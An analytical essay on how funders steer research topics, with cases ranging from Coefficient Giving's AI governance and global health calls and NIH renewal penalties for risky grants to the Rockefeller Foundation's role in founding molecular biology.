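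Open Philanthropy would consider exceptional proposals outside the six areas, but these also had to be relevant to mitigating catastrophic risks, so the exception wouldn't have helped the lecturer with her original question.

In 2020 the funder had described an even more tolerant approach. It was willing to support immediate, practical work on AI governance by people with no interest in transformative AI, as long as its own staff thought the work had a decent chance of improving the eventual outcome. The funder did not withdraw this principle in its call, but it asked applicants to explain the connection to that outcome themselves in their theory of change. To do that well, they had to learn how the staff thought.

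Open Philanthropy also offered to show strong applications to more than 20 other donors. It estimated that together they would give more than $50 million to the area in 2024, when all philanthropy motivated by catastrophic risk from AI probably came to less than $200 million a year. Applicants who agreed to share their proposals therefore had a substantially better chance of being funded. But each of these donors gave far less than Open Philanthropy and was typically interested in only a narrow range of projects, and as a group they did not act on most of its recommendations. Because they heard about projects from the same staff who ran the call, they could fund a proposal that the staff liked but could not fund themselves, but were unlikely to see one that the staff had rejected as irrelevant.

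The call named five funders that applicants could approach directly, including Founders Pledge and Longview Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy chose them as examples because they shared some of its interests, so small projects on catastrophic risk had a better chance of funding from them than projects on other topics.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* did become more welcoming politically. By the time the call closed, it stated that AI governance is a bipartisan issue and invited applicants from across the political spectrum, neither of which the August 2025 version did. A funder can use hints to widen its pool of applicants as well as to narrow it, although this hint concerned politics and not the subject matter of the research.

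### From proposals to projects the funder designs

Coefficient Giving said it had closed the call to give staff more time to find and fill gaps that might be critical to handling transformative AI. It expected its overall spending on AI governance to grow in 2026 and thought it would probably open more calls, but had not decided when.

Before the call closed, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team, complained in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that funders did not receive promising applications for most of the work they considered desirable. His examples included better ways for companies and countries to de-escalate a crisis, technology to verify that states are keeping to an AI treaty, and policy work in neglected countries. Under what he called "active grantmaking", staff work out what project would fill a gap, look for a suitable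 founder and persuade that person to take the money, and the founder's strengths and views then reshape the plan.

The funder was overwhelmed by strong applications but still didn't get the ones it most wanted. This fits the evidence from the NIH, where calls mostly attracted scientists who already worked close to the topic. It isn't a clean test, though, because the AI governance call didn't describe most of these gaps in any detail, so applicants may not have known that the funder wanted proposals on them.

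In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) confirmed that his team had to close the call to make the change, and said he would rather have had enough staff for both. Finding founders takes far more staff time per dollar than assessing applications or renewals. Money was much less of a constraint, since he expected Coefficient Giving to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI grants in 2026. He added that money from other sources was scarcer than Coefficient Giving's own.

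The funder had become steadily more specific about what it wanted. It had no concrete list of goals in 2020, published six broad subject areas in 2024, and by late 2025 was describing individual projects it wanted someone to start. This is not necessarily explicit direction, since a founder can still refuse or change the plan, but the funder now often chooses the problem before it knows who will work on it. In Coefficient Giving's letter for 2025, Berger praised the older habit of funding any opportunity above the bar because it is relatively neutral between strategies and leaves room for grantees' knowledge. The open call had worked roughly that way, within its limits. Closing it removed an obvious place to send ideas that nobody at the funder had thought of.

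Coefficient Giving still accepts some outside ideas. In September 2026 it launched a public call for people who want to start ambitious AI safety initiatives. According to Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, it is also paying a bounty for successful referrals and contacting possible founders directly. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) mentions an initial grant of $10 million that staff approved 12 days after the first conversation. In the same update, the funder warns that it will keep rejecting many good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. A researcher with a modest project on an unlisted topic might have found the old call easier to use.

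### A new topic in June 2026

Coefficient Giving opened a call on a different AI topic five months after the governance call closed. *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* (Mousa, 2026) announced the call on 19 June. It invited work on how very rapid AI progress might affect health and incomes, especially those of the world's poor, and directed proposals about extinction-level threats to the funder's separate AI programme.

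| | AI governance call | Global health call |
|---|---|---|
| Open to applications | July 2024 to January 2026 | June to August 2026 |
| Expected total | Not stated | $10 to $30 million |
| Main concern | Global catastrophe | Abrupt change short of catastrophe |
| Size of grants | Usually $200,000 to $2 million a year at first | From under $100,000 to $10 million in total |
| Usual length | One to two years at first | Up to two years |
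| New organisations | Only for a focused project | Especially welcome |

The funder was open about wanting to create a field. It hoped to attract people who had never worked on the future of AI, and cared more about getting them to work on the problem than about funding papers they had already planned. It wrote that the best applicants would probably surprise it, and that it was not committed to funding its own example projects.

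Universities may pass on such a message in a simpler form. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* advised academics considering the call to study the "extensive list of example projects". This was sensible advice, but it makes a list that the funder offered as an illustration more like a set of instructions. Applicants look for clues in other calls too. In a comment on Mousa's announcement, David Reinstein recalled which three criteria had mattered most in the first stage of the AI governance call and asked whether the announced call had a similar shortlist.

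The lecturer would have a better chance here than under the governance call, but only if she changed her question again. One example project is a small team inside a poorer country's government that would redesign cash transfers to withstand labour market disruption. The call was also open to work on rich countries, so she could propose to study how her own country's benefits would cope if AI put many people out of work. Her original question would still fit poorly, because Coefficient Giving wanted work on a world that AI has drastically transformed, and she wants to know who is losing benefits now.

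If she works in Europe, she could look for that from a donor with a different purpose, the European AI & Society Fund, which supports organisations that want to shape AI in the public interest on subjects such as healthcare, migration and consumer rights. According to its *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026*, the fund distributed €2.4 million of new funding in 2025 and received a record 325 proposals. That is about €7,400 per proposal, and the fund's total is less than Coefficient Giving's governance call could offer a single new grantee over two years.

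## Short grants, renewal and safer topics in physics and biomedicine

A funder with no preferences about topics can still favour some of them through the length of its grants and what it requires for renewal, because some questions take five years to yield results rather than one. Coefficient Giving's initial grants in AI governance typically last one to two years, which may be plenty for a policy paper but would be short for most laboratory work. Much of the evidence on how such terms affect research comes from biomedicine and physics, where a scientist who fails to renew a grant may have to lay off staff.

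### A review after two years or after five

Suppose a physicist can choose between a safe topic and a novel one. The funder has no opinion about either and will renew her grant if she has a publishable result by the review. Her chances are as follows.

| | Safe topic | Novel topic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result by the end of year two | 80% | 30% | 2.7 to 1 |
| Result by the end of year five | 95% | 75% | 1.3 to 1 |

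She is 2.7 times as likely to keep her funding with the safe topic as with the novel one if the review comes after two years, but only about 1.3 times as likely if it comes after five. She may still prefer the novel topic because success there would matter more. But if she multiplies the value of each result by the chance of having it in time, the novel result must be worth 2.7 times as much as the safe one to make the topics equally attractive under the two-year review.

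The early review also shifts the field toward safe topics when nobody chooses a topic with the funder in mind. If 100 scientists work on safe topics and 100 on novel ones, 80 safe projects and 30 novel ones survive a review after two years, and the novel share of the field falls from 50% to 27%. If the review came after five years, the novel share would be 44%.

Repeated reviews make the difference much larger. A scientist who must start a new topic after each two-year review has a 64% chance of passing two in a row with safe topics and a 9% chance with novel ones, a ratio of about 7 to 1.

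The renewal date matters only because of what the funder requires then. If a funder held a review after two years but accepted a well-run experiment that failed, a novel topic would be at much less of a disadvantage. A scientist with two grants could also satisfy one panel with a safe topic and spend the rest of her time on a novel one.

### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder of biomedical research in the United States, gives its scientists more time and more room to fail than the NIH does. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared HHMI investigators with similar scientists who depended on NIH grants. HHMI appointed people for five years at a time, while a standard NIH grant ran for three to five, so the official terms were fairly close.

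The larger difference came at the end of the term. HHMI's first review was lenient, and an investigator who failed a review received two more years of money to wind down the work. NIH grantees who failed to win a renewal lost the grant. HHMI also funds people instead of projects, so an investigator whose plan isn't working can drop it and try something else.

Because HHMI picks outstanding scientists, comparing them with the average NIH grantee would show little about the effect of its methods. The three economists therefore compared 73 investigators appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards, such as Pew and Searle scholarships. They estimated from each scientist's record how likely HHMI was to appoint them, and gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled its investigators. They then compared how much each group's work changed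 after the appointments, which removes any constant difference in ability between the groups.

The HHMI investigators published about 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% for citations. They also published about 35% more flops, which the economists defined as papers cited less than the same scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment. The extra flops may not reflect more risk-taking, because scientists who publish 39% more papers should have more flops anyway. The stronger evidence is that the investigators' lead over the comparison group was much larger in top-cited papers than in total papers.

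The investigators also changed direction more. Professional indexers label biomedical papers with keywords, and the keywords on the investigators' later papers overlapped less with those on their earlier ones and had entered the literature more recently.

HHMI may have chosen people who were about to do something new anyway, in which case some of the apparent effect is due to selection. Weighting can correct for differences in scientists' records, but not for what a selection committee learns from their plans or referees. The comparison also can't separate the effects of time, tolerance, freedom, money and prestige, because HHMI investigators received all of them together.

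Other research on exceptional science has similar results but a different weakness. Laudel and Gläser describe two projects that began with outstanding discoveries and looked for what they had in common. Hollingsworth found that major discoveries were more frequent in small, flexible organisations with a lot of autonomy, and Heinze and colleagues found that creative work was associated with small groups and stable sponsorship. Because both projects started from successes, they can't show how many groups with stable funding achieved nothing remarkable.

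### Prizes and project grants

In *The Drawbacks of Project Funding for Epistemic Innovation*, Franssen, Scholten and colleagues (2018) compared prizes with project grants in eight case studies of successful Dutch research groups. An applicant for a project grant must describe the work in advance, and that description becomes the standard for judging it. A prize rewards work the winner has already done, and the money isn't tied to a new project.

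The prize winners used their money more flexibly, changing how they spent it as the research went on. They also invested in their wider organisations, with effects beyond any single project, and departed further from their fields' usual methods and ways of working. Franssen and colleagues conclude that the growing dominance of project grants is a problem for innovation and that researchers still need some money that doesn't require a proposal.

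Eight cases can show how flexible money can help, but they are too few to estimate how often it does. Prizes also go to people who have already succeeded, so they may free a professor from the two-year review in the example above but do little for someone who has yet to produce a first result.

### Which NIH grants win renewal

HHMI may encourage risk more than the NIH does even if NIH panels don't penalize it. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) make this point about the earlier comparison in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, then examine NIH renewals directly. They studied 103,164 funding periods between 1980 and 2015 under the R01, the NIH's standard grant for scientists who run their own laboratories. About 45% of these periods led to a renewal.

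They judged how risky each grant was in four ways, all based on the papers it produced. The table shows how much lower the renewal rate was for the riskiest tenth of grants than for the safest tenth. The estimates adjust for the scientists' age, citations, earlier funding, institution and field.

| Kind of risk | How the papers reveal it | Gap in renewal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap between the most and least cited papers | 9.5 percentage points |
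| Disruption | Later authors cite a paper but ignore the work it built on | 11.1 percentage points |
| Pivoting | Combinations of keywords that are new for this scientist | 6.9 percentage points |
| Standing out | Combinations of keywords that nobody else funded in the field uses | 4.0 percentage points |

The penalty for pivoting was about as large when the scientist's original proposal already departed from earlier work. A scientist can therefore carry out a change of direction that one panel approved and still have a harder time with the next panel.

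Novelty, by contrast, was an advantage at renewal. Grants did better if their papers combined keywords that had first appeared together in the biomedical literature only recently, and this advantage was about as large as the penalty for risk. The physicist's second topic is therefore at a disadvantage because its results are slow and uncertain, not because it is new. A panel may rate a new technique that quickly produces papers very highly and an old problem that nobody has managed to solve poorly.

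Even successful applicants often produce results slowly. In the data, about 21% of the papers that credited an R01 grant came out more than a year after the grant's funding ended, usually too late for the renewal panel to consider.

These findings are associations, as Azoulay and Greenblatt stress, and other explanations are possible. The data do not show who applied for renewal, so some scientists with risky grants may have chosen not to apply. In a newer summary of the paper, Azoulay and Greenblatt define risk-taking as a choice made before the work begins, but their measures depend on how the work turned out. A grant that produced one famous paper and one uncited paper may have funded risky work, or the scientist may just have published a weak paper.

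The economists also asked whether the penalty for risk was too large. Among grants that won renewal, the riskier ones generally produced papers that patents cited more often, which suggests that panels set a higher bar for them. However, one of the four measures gave the opposite result once the economists adjusted for the first grant's productivity. The average quality of the risky grants that were renewed also can't show how good the rejected ones would have been.

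The penalty was larger for new investigators on most measures. Members of the National Academy of Sciences seemed to face a smaller one, although there were too few of them for a precise estimate. The larger penalty for new investigators may be understandable, because panels have little else to judge them by, but it gives the researchers with the least security the strongest reason to be careful.

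### How scientists adapt, and who can refuse

Renewal data don't show what scientists do beforehand to improve their chances. For *The art of getting funded*, Laudel (2006) interviewed experimental physicists at Australian and German universities, where shrinking budgets had made them more dependent on outside grants. The physicists responded by being selective about which outside funds to pursue and by adapting their research.

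Scientists' strategies differed between the two countries because of funding conditions, and top scientists used different strategies from the rest. Adaptation affected the subject, quality and innovativeness of the research. Laudel expects the same in any field that needs expensive resources and has moved from recurrent funding, which universities provide without competition, to outside grants.

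Recurrent funding makes it easier to resist a funder's preferences because a scientist can spend it on a slow question while a grant pays for a quick one. Having several funders can also help. Morris and Rip found in 2006 that scientists could "pick and mix" among funding schemes and sources. Many R01 holders also had other support, but for many of them the choice was largely between grants from the same dominant funder, the NIH. Only about 40% of the papers they published during a grant credited that grant, and about 60% of the rest had NIH support through the scientist's other grants or a co-author's.

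Katalin Karikó, a biochemist whose research on messenger RNA contributed to the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna Covid-19 vaccines, had no such protection but still refused to adapt. According to *How scientists interpret and address funding criteria* (O'Kane, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), she never won a major NIH grant. She was demoted and had to keep finding new laboratories and supervisors with resources she could use. Her collaborator Drew Weissman recalled reviewers telling them that messenger RNA would not make a good treatment. That objection is closer to Azoulay and Greenblatt's idea of risk than to novelty. Karikó is famous because she turned out to be right, so her story can't show how often reviewers are right to reject an unlikely idea.

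Most scientists who want grants try harder to please reviewers. O'Kane and colleagues interviewed more than forty scientists who had led projects funded by New Zealand's Health Research Council. To win funding, they had to show that their research was feasible and suited the council's mission, and that their team had strong credentials. Meeting these criteria improved the proposals, but some scientists conformed to them so closely that their research became less novel. The study covers only successful applicants, not those who conformed just as closely and still failed.

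For *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice*, Meirmans (2024) held group sessions with researchers in permanent and temporary jobs. The participants worried less about misconduct than about predictable, fashionable, short-sighted science that promised too much. In *The Way We Ask for Money*, Serrano Velarde (2018) cites evidence that researchers in competitive funding systems tend to publish more papers but in less prominent journals. This is roughly what one would expect if they chose topics that produce results steadily.

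Scientists' own accounts also suggest that the pressure is widespread. Azoulay and Greenblatt report a 2021 survey by Collison and colleagues of scientists supported by Fast Grants, a programme set up during the Covid-19 pandemic to fund research quickly. In the survey, 78% said that if funding agencies' demands did not constrain them, they would change their research programmes significantly, for instance by moving to new topics or testing ideas that others thought unlikely to succeed. This is easy to say in a survey, and scientists who had that freedom might find other reasons to stay with a familiar topic.

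### Two groups of biomedical researchers in Copenhagen

*Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain* (Kladakis, Aagaard and Hansen, 2022) compares scientists with long and short funding in the same faculty at the University of Copenhagen. It draws on interviews with ten biomedical scientists in 2016. Five worked in an ordinary department that trained medical students and relied on university money and small project grants. The other five worked in two specialised centres with no formal teaching duties. A private foundation linked to a large Danish drug company had given the centres ten-year grants.

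All five centre scientists said they could mostly study what interested them, but only one of the five department scientists could do the research they ideally wanted to do. One wrote down ideas and put them in a drawer because there was no money to pursue them.

The department scientists joined one another's projects and moved between topics more often, hoping that one would attract a grant. Those without research money could keep their jobs by teaching more, but this left less time to produce the papers they needed for the next application. The scientists said that diabetes, obesity and ageing attracted money, while high blood pressure, kidney research and basic physiology did not. One said that a speciality had disappeared from the faculty because it had no commercial potential.

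The centre scientists were free within the areas that funders had prioritised. The foundation did not need to tell them which diseases to study if the centres recruited people who already worked on the ones it favoured, and a department scientist claimed that the university did hire with the foundations' interests in mind. Much of the foundation's influence on the centres therefore probably came through who was hired, whereas the department scientists described adapting their work to suit funders.

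Even ten-year grants did not make the centre scientists bold. A group leader said that his group could not do anything risky "with the current time horizon". Another scientist was turning towards drugs that would be easy to sell, hoping to make the work more "grant worthy". A third said that a group with ten possible projects would submit the one that best fitted a funding call, even if its members found another more interesting.

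The centre scientists had long-term funding, but they also competed for outside grants, which required a steady stream of publications. The next application could be due long before the centre's funding ended. A long grant therefore protects a slow project only if the scientist doesn't need anything else, such as another grant, in the meantime.

Ten interviews can't establish how common any of this is. Kladakis and colleagues chose the two groups knowing that only one was short of money, and they call Denmark an extreme case because private foundations pay for so much of its medical research. They also admit they aren't qualified to judge whether the department scientists were simply weaker researchers.

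Grant records support part of what the scientists said. Madsen and Aagaard examined nearly 20,000 grants from 15 Danish funders and found that the best-funded 20% of grantees received 75% of the money. Public and private funders largely favoured the same fields, so a scientist whose topic the foundations ignored was less likely to find public money than the number of funders would imply. Kladakis and colleagues suspect that the foundations contributed to this overlap. Scientists with private money publish more, which helps them win public grants, so public money may end up going to the topics the foundations favour.

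### Gaps between grants

Even when a funder renews a grant, a gap in funding before the renewal can do harm. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) linked university records to US earnings, tax and census data to track laboratory staff when NIH funding lapsed for more than 30 days. In laboratories with only one R01 grant, an interruption raised the probability that a person was no longer working in the United States by 3 percentage points, an increase of 40%.

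About half of the people who stopped working in the United States because of a funding interruption appeared to have left the country permanently, and they were 90% less likely to publish in a given year. Those who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than people in laboratories without an interruption. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers were among the most affected.

The study examines only careers, but funding gaps probably affect topics too. A laboratory that loses the only person who can run a difficult experiment may not be able to return to it when the money arrives. The risk of a gap gives the head of a laboratory another reason to choose work that will impress a panel quickly. A laboratory with two grants that end at different times can keep its staff through a gap and take on a slower project.

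Even a long NIH grant is less secure than its official length suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* explains that before 2025 the NIH often approved four or five years of work but usually paid for 12 months at a time. Each year it typically checked progress and then released the next instalment without a new competition.

These yearly renewals have become less reliable. Grant Witness is a project that tracks disruptions to US research grants. Its *Overdue Grant Renewals at NIH and AHRQ* (2026), which also covers the smaller Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), reports that the number of late renewals partway through 2026 had already passed the figures for 2023 and 2024. In 2025, 39 grants ended after the scientists had waited a long time for a decision. Grant Witness has found no clear pattern in which grants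 or recipients face delays. If there is none, scientists can't protect themselves by switching to a favoured topic, though they can avoid projects that would be ruined by a few months without money.

The NIH also terminated 2,291 grants and froze another 1,534 mid-project between February and August 2025, according to a study described in CIDRAP's *Women, early-career investigators hit hardest by 2025 NIH grant cuts* (2026). R&D World's *Women, early-career scientists bore the brunt of 2025 NIH grant cuts* reports that the study concluded graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and assistant professors were among the most vulnerable because they typically depend on a single grant. These are much the same people who suffer most from a gap in funding.

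### What short grants are good for

Short grants let a funder stop weak work sooner. Suppose a funder supports 100 projects at $400,000 a year each, and 20 of them are hopeless. If the funder can identify those 20 and end their funding after two years instead of five, it saves $1.2 million on each, or $24 million in all. That would pay for 30 more two-year grants. A funder that can't tell good applicants from bad ones in advance has a strong reason to want short grants.

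A slow project and a hopeless one can look the same after two years. Of the 100 novel projects in the earlier example, 70 have no result by then. Only 25 of these will still have none by year five, so a funder that stops all 70 ends 25 projects that would have failed and 45 that would have succeeded. The funder would do better if its reviewers could judge unfinished work, but doing so takes more time and expertise than counting papers.

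Short grants also free up money for newcomers. A funder that can support 100 laboratories at a time can award about 50 grants each year if they last two years, and 20 if they last five. Some of those will go to people who already have grants. At the NIH in 2015, 34.5% of applications to renew an R01-type grant succeeded, compared with 16.1% of applications for a new one. But when a grantee has to compete again, the money can go to someone new, which can't happen in the middle of a ten-year award. The department scientists in Copenhagen complained that huge grants to centres had replaced the small ones that once kept their groups going.

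Azoulay and Greenblatt accept that some extra scrutiny of risky projects may be justified. Scientists may be overconfident about their ideas, and a public agency has to show politicians a record of steady success. But they object that the penalty for risk seems too large, especially in new areas of research, where reviewers know least about what a project might be worth.

A funder can also offer different terms for different kinds of work. The NIH has separate awards for high-risk research, but in 2021 it made only 106 of them, equal to 1.4% of the number of R01-type awards. So most scientists with a slow or unlikely idea still have to apply through the ordinary system or find another funder.

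A funder can also make the first review the easiest one, as HHMI did. This gives people time to fail when they have just started on something new, whereas the NIH's penalty for risk is larger for new investigators. HHMI could be lenient partly because it had already chosen scientists with excellent records. A funder knows much less about someone without a record, and a short first grant is a fairly cheap way to find out more.

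## The Rockefeller Foundation and the making of molecular biology

A funder that knows little about a scientist can make a short first grant or send someone to the laboratory to talk. The Rockefeller Foundation made many such visits in the 1930s. Warren Weaver, who had started out as a mathematics teacher, directed its natural sciences division from 1932. He toured universities, discussed scientists' plans with them and chose projects that used physics and chemistry to study living things. In 1938 he began calling this work molecular biology. A memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024) credits him with a profound influence on biology worldwide, though historians have argued for decades about whether he deserves that credit.

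### Too small for all of science, large enough for part of it

Rockefeller's charities had long avoided choosing research projects. Kohler's *The Management of Science* (1976) puts their spending on the natural and medical sciences between 1913 and 1933 at $45 million, nearly all of it for buildings and endowments. The universities decided what to study. This suited the trustees, who worried that the public would accuse the foundation of dictating the course of science.

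By the mid-1920s American universities had outgrown this kind of help. Columbia's endowment had reached $69 million and Harvard's $65 million. Kohler's *A Policy for the Advancement of Science* (1978) quotes Raymond Fosdick, Rockefeller's chief counsel, writing in 1927 that the charities' funds were now "relatively insignificant". In 1928 Fosdick merged the charities into one foundation, which would fund agreed projects by individual scientists. The foundation could still dominate a small part of academic science, though no longer the whole.

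It is hard to say exactly how dominant the foundation became. Kohler calls the large private foundations the most significant patrons of American academic science before the Second World War because government and industry, though they spent more, designed and did the research themselves. He gives no percentage for biology, and the foundation's share must have varied by subject. Nutrition research, for example, had plenty of money from government agencies and drug companies. The grantees' universities also paid the overheads, so many grantees could probably have kept their jobs without Weaver's money, though they might have had to do without expensive instruments.

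### Why the foundation chose biology

The natural sciences division might easily have concentrated on agriculture and forestry. In September 1930 Max Mason, the foundation's president, persuaded the plant physiologist Herman Spoehr to run it, and Spoehr proposed research on the basic sciences behind both. He resigned within a year. Mason, a mathematical physicist, then chose his former student Weaver, who thought the long-term future of physical science lay in its application to biology. Kohler concludes that the choice of field was largely a matter of historical contingency.

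Weaver's first plan also covered the earth and atmosphere, psychology and the theory of probability. Mason removed most of this, and the trustees dropped earth science in 1934. The Depression had reduced the yield on the foundation's securities from 6.59% of their book value in 1929 to 4.21% in 1933, and the trustees did not want large new schemes. This left Weaver with one theme, the physics and chemistry of "vital processes", and when the foundation's finances recovered, that theme grew fastest.

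The theme was not original. T. H. Morgan and his fellow geneticists were already saying that the next major advance would be a chemical understanding of the gene, and research on embryos and hormones was also moving towards chemistry. So Weaver could find people who already asked the questions he valued. But biologists knew how hard such research was, and many of the people with the right techniques were physicists and chemists working on other problems.

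### How Weaver found and shaped projects

Weaver was a grantmaker, a member of a funder's staff who finds, assesses and recommends grants. He had to judge work in eight disciplines, none of them his own. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, he taught himself enough science to talk to researchers and built on contacts that earlier Rockefeller boards had made in Europe and the United States. At first he relied on outside committees to judge applicants, but as he gained confidence he looked for scientists himself.

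He did much of this in person. His diary for 1935 and 1936 covers interviews with scientists, tours of universities and laboratories, and a European trip from 1 to 27 May 1935, according to a catalogue entry on Empire ADC, a guide to archives in New York State. He and his colleagues also exchanged letters about what they could get approved. In November 1936, he told W. E. Tisdale, an officer, that the strict limits of the past two years were ending, and urged him to look for larger grants.

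Scientists could learn a lot from a well-informed foundation officer who visited them. They also had good reason to listen when an officer hinted at what might be fundable, because the trustees could not judge the work, saw little explanation in advance, and could not tell whether the officers had brought them the best proposals. Kohler writes that Weaver could often "discreetly" influence a project before the foundation approved it. Some grantmakers today also advise the people they fund, but Weaver was inventing the role as he went.

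The foundation had several ways to pay for research, and they gave its officers different amounts of control.

| Form of support | Size or purpose | Who decided how to use or award it |
|---|---|---|
| Capital grant | Buildings and endowment | The university |
| Fluid research grant | Any research at a university | The university |
| Fellowship | Training and recruitment | Mostly expert committees |
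| Grant-in-aid | $100 to $1,000, meant for former fellows in their first jobs | Foundation officers |
| Project grant | About $6,700 a year, usually for three years | Foundation officers |

Weaver had intended to combine these forms, but the financial crisis of 1933 and 1934 forced him to rely on project grants, which turned out to suit him very well. Each paid for a planned piece of work, usually applying a physical technique to a biological problem, and many required a physical scientist and a biologist to work together. A chemist who wanted a grant therefore had a reason to find a biologist, and an officer who had visited both their laboratories was well placed to introduce them. One early grant brought together the physicist Niels Bohr, the chemist George von Hevesy and the physiologist August Krogh to use radioactive isotopes in physiology. Another paid the chemist Harold Urey and a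 group of biologists and biochemists at Columbia to study the biological effects of heavy water.

Instruments could influence research for longer than a single grant. In Sweden, the foundation supported The Svedberg, who was adapting the ultracentrifuge to biochemistry. This machine spins a solution so fast that large molecules such as proteins settle out, which lets researchers estimate their size. The foundation also paid for several of the first ultracentrifuges in the United States. A laboratory that owns one has good reason to keep studying large molecules after the grant ends.

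By the end of 1934 Weaver had selected 39 projects, 31 of them in the United States. Sixteen were in biochemistry and biophysics, ten in physiology and embryology, seven in hormones and nutrition, and six in genetics. At the average rate, the 39 projects together would have cost about $260,000 a year. The division had spent $11.9 million between 1929 and 1932, two-thirds of it on capital grants, so Weaver was trying to change biology with much less money than his predecessors had spent on buildings and endowments. The leading recipients in the following years included Linus Pauling at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), who studied chemical bonds; George Beadle and Edward Tatum, who worked on how genes govern metabolism; and William Astbury, who used X-rays to study the structure of large biological molecules.

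Weaver said he wanted fields that had some success behind them, obvious potential and too little money. Embryology was healthy but not yet ready for the new techniques, so he let it stay small. He called biophysics an "orphan subject". Able young physicists avoided it because it offered no reasonable chance of a permanent job. To change that, the foundation would have had to pay for professorships and laboratories, which it was unwilling to do in 1938. Three-year grants could draw an established physicist into a biological problem but could not give a student a career in biophysics.

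### Objections inside the foundation

People within the foundation saw this danger. In 1934 Fosdick led a review of its work and wrote that if a foundation announced an interest in anthropology or astronomy, plenty of institutions would "develop a zeal" for it. He warned that money brought "power to establish trends and styles of intellectual endeavour". He expected this to happen without any instruction from the foundation.

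Fosdick asked several scientists to assess Weaver's programme. Henry Dakin, who ran a private laboratory in physiological chemistry, wanted less planning and more opportunism. Simon Flexner, who chaired the group, was the most hostile. He argued that a plan would close off some areas and tempt scientists into others for the grants rather than out of interest in the subject. He also suspected that officers "captivated by their own notions" might have imposed their ideas on laboratories, and said he could probably point to projects that scientists had framed to fit the foundation's scheme.

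Flexner had his own interests as director of the Rockefeller Institute, where department heads chose their own problems. Kohler suggests that Fosdick may have picked Flexner as chairman because he was unsympathetic. Still, Flexner was describing adaptation, and he thought he had seen examples of it.

Fosdick dismissed most of the criticism as an old quarrel about planning. He warned Weaver to be more cautious, but the review strengthened the officers. To cut spending, the foundation abolished the fluid grants that universities could spend as they wished, which removed some of the money that would have let scientists ignore Weaver's preferences. It also told the officers to make the most of grants for individual research linked to their programmes.

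### Weaver's own estimate of his influence

In 1936 Weaver tried to assess what his programme had changed. He admitted that a considerable part of the money had only increased the amount of research in the chosen fields, without significantly changing its nature or quality. But he also claimed that the programme had led to "certain reorientations of interest which would not have occurred" without it. He cited Pauling, Astbury, the Bohr group and a few others as evidence.

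Weaver thus believed that his programme had worked partly by selection and partly by adaptation. Because he was reporting to the people who paid him, his admission of selection is more convincing than his claim of adaptation. He also said that the programme's main success was still potential.

Kohler thinks the programme did change the direction of biochemistry. Few recipients of its biochemistry and biophysics grants were biochemists in the usual sense, and the older leaders of American biochemistry were not among them. Weaver thought outsiders were doing the best work and paid them to continue it. By the late 1930s a new generation of biochemists, many of them from the programme, knew how to use isotopes and ultracentrifuges. Funding outsiders and younger scientists can change a discipline a great deal even if its senior members never change their minds.

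### Managers, social control and technique

Kohler sees Weaver as a manager of science who set priorities for a whole area, looked for weak points and provided for future growth, but "did not intrude on the actual process of research". On this account, the foundation's influence came mostly before the grant, when an officer and a scientist settled what the project would be. Kohler developed the argument in his 1991 book *Partners in Science*, where he wrote that Weaver cared less about solving particular problems than about helping people who worked across disciplines.

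Lily Kay's *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993) argues that leading scientists and the foundations that supported them systematically directed biology towards a preconceived vision of science and society. Some of the Rockefeller Foundation's language supports her argument. Mason said that the foundation's work on human behaviour aimed at "control through understanding", in a passage from Kay's book quoted in CounterPunch's *The Meaning of Life* (2017). In 1934 Weaver asked whether genetics might allow people "to breed, in the future, superior men", and whether science could bring sex under rational control.

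At least some of this language has a less sinister explanation. Weaver had to win over trustees who doubted that basic research was any use during a depression, one of whom wanted to spend a large part of the money on studying crime. According to Kohler, talk of a new science of man protected Weaver's programme while it was vulnerable, and Weaver relied on it less as the programme became secure. In 1937 the foundation moved research on hormones and the biology of sex to its medical division, and Weaver was rather relieved. If social control had been his main purpose, he would hardly have been glad to lose the subjects closest to it. This doesn't refute Kay, because the foundation kept funding those subjects, and she also argues that biologists came to picture life as something made of parts that an expert could adjust.

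Robert Sinsheimer, who taught biophysics at Caltech from 1957 to 1977, rejected the whole approach on the *Letters* page of Caltech's magazine (1993). He wrote that scientists "don't think that way", and that molecular biology arose when it did because new tools, including isotopes, ultracentrifuges and X-ray diffraction, made it possible. But the foundation had paid for much of the early biological work with these tools, so it still has a role in that explanation. Sinsheimer also joined Caltech two decades after the events in dispute. His letter is more persuasive about motives, since a biologist can use a technique without sharing the hopes of whoever paid for it.

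The Caltech biologists and the foundation were "cut of the same cultural cloth", in a phrase that Sinsheimer quotes, and Kay did not claim that the foundation had to win over unwilling scientists. This makes her thesis hard to test, because a funder leaves little evidence of influence over grantees who already agree with it.

Pnina Abir-Am had raised a different objection in 1982, in the journal *Social Studies of Science*. García Deister (2011) summarises her argument in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología*. The foundation's policy was to transfer technology from physics to biology, and it funded well-chosen scientists with a talent for administration who would apply tools from physics to biological problems. Abir-Am called this the colonisation of biology by physics. The policy sped up the study of life at the molecular level, but in her view it did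 not directly create the discipline that emerged in the 1960s, and the foundation's contribution to that discipline was more apparent than real.

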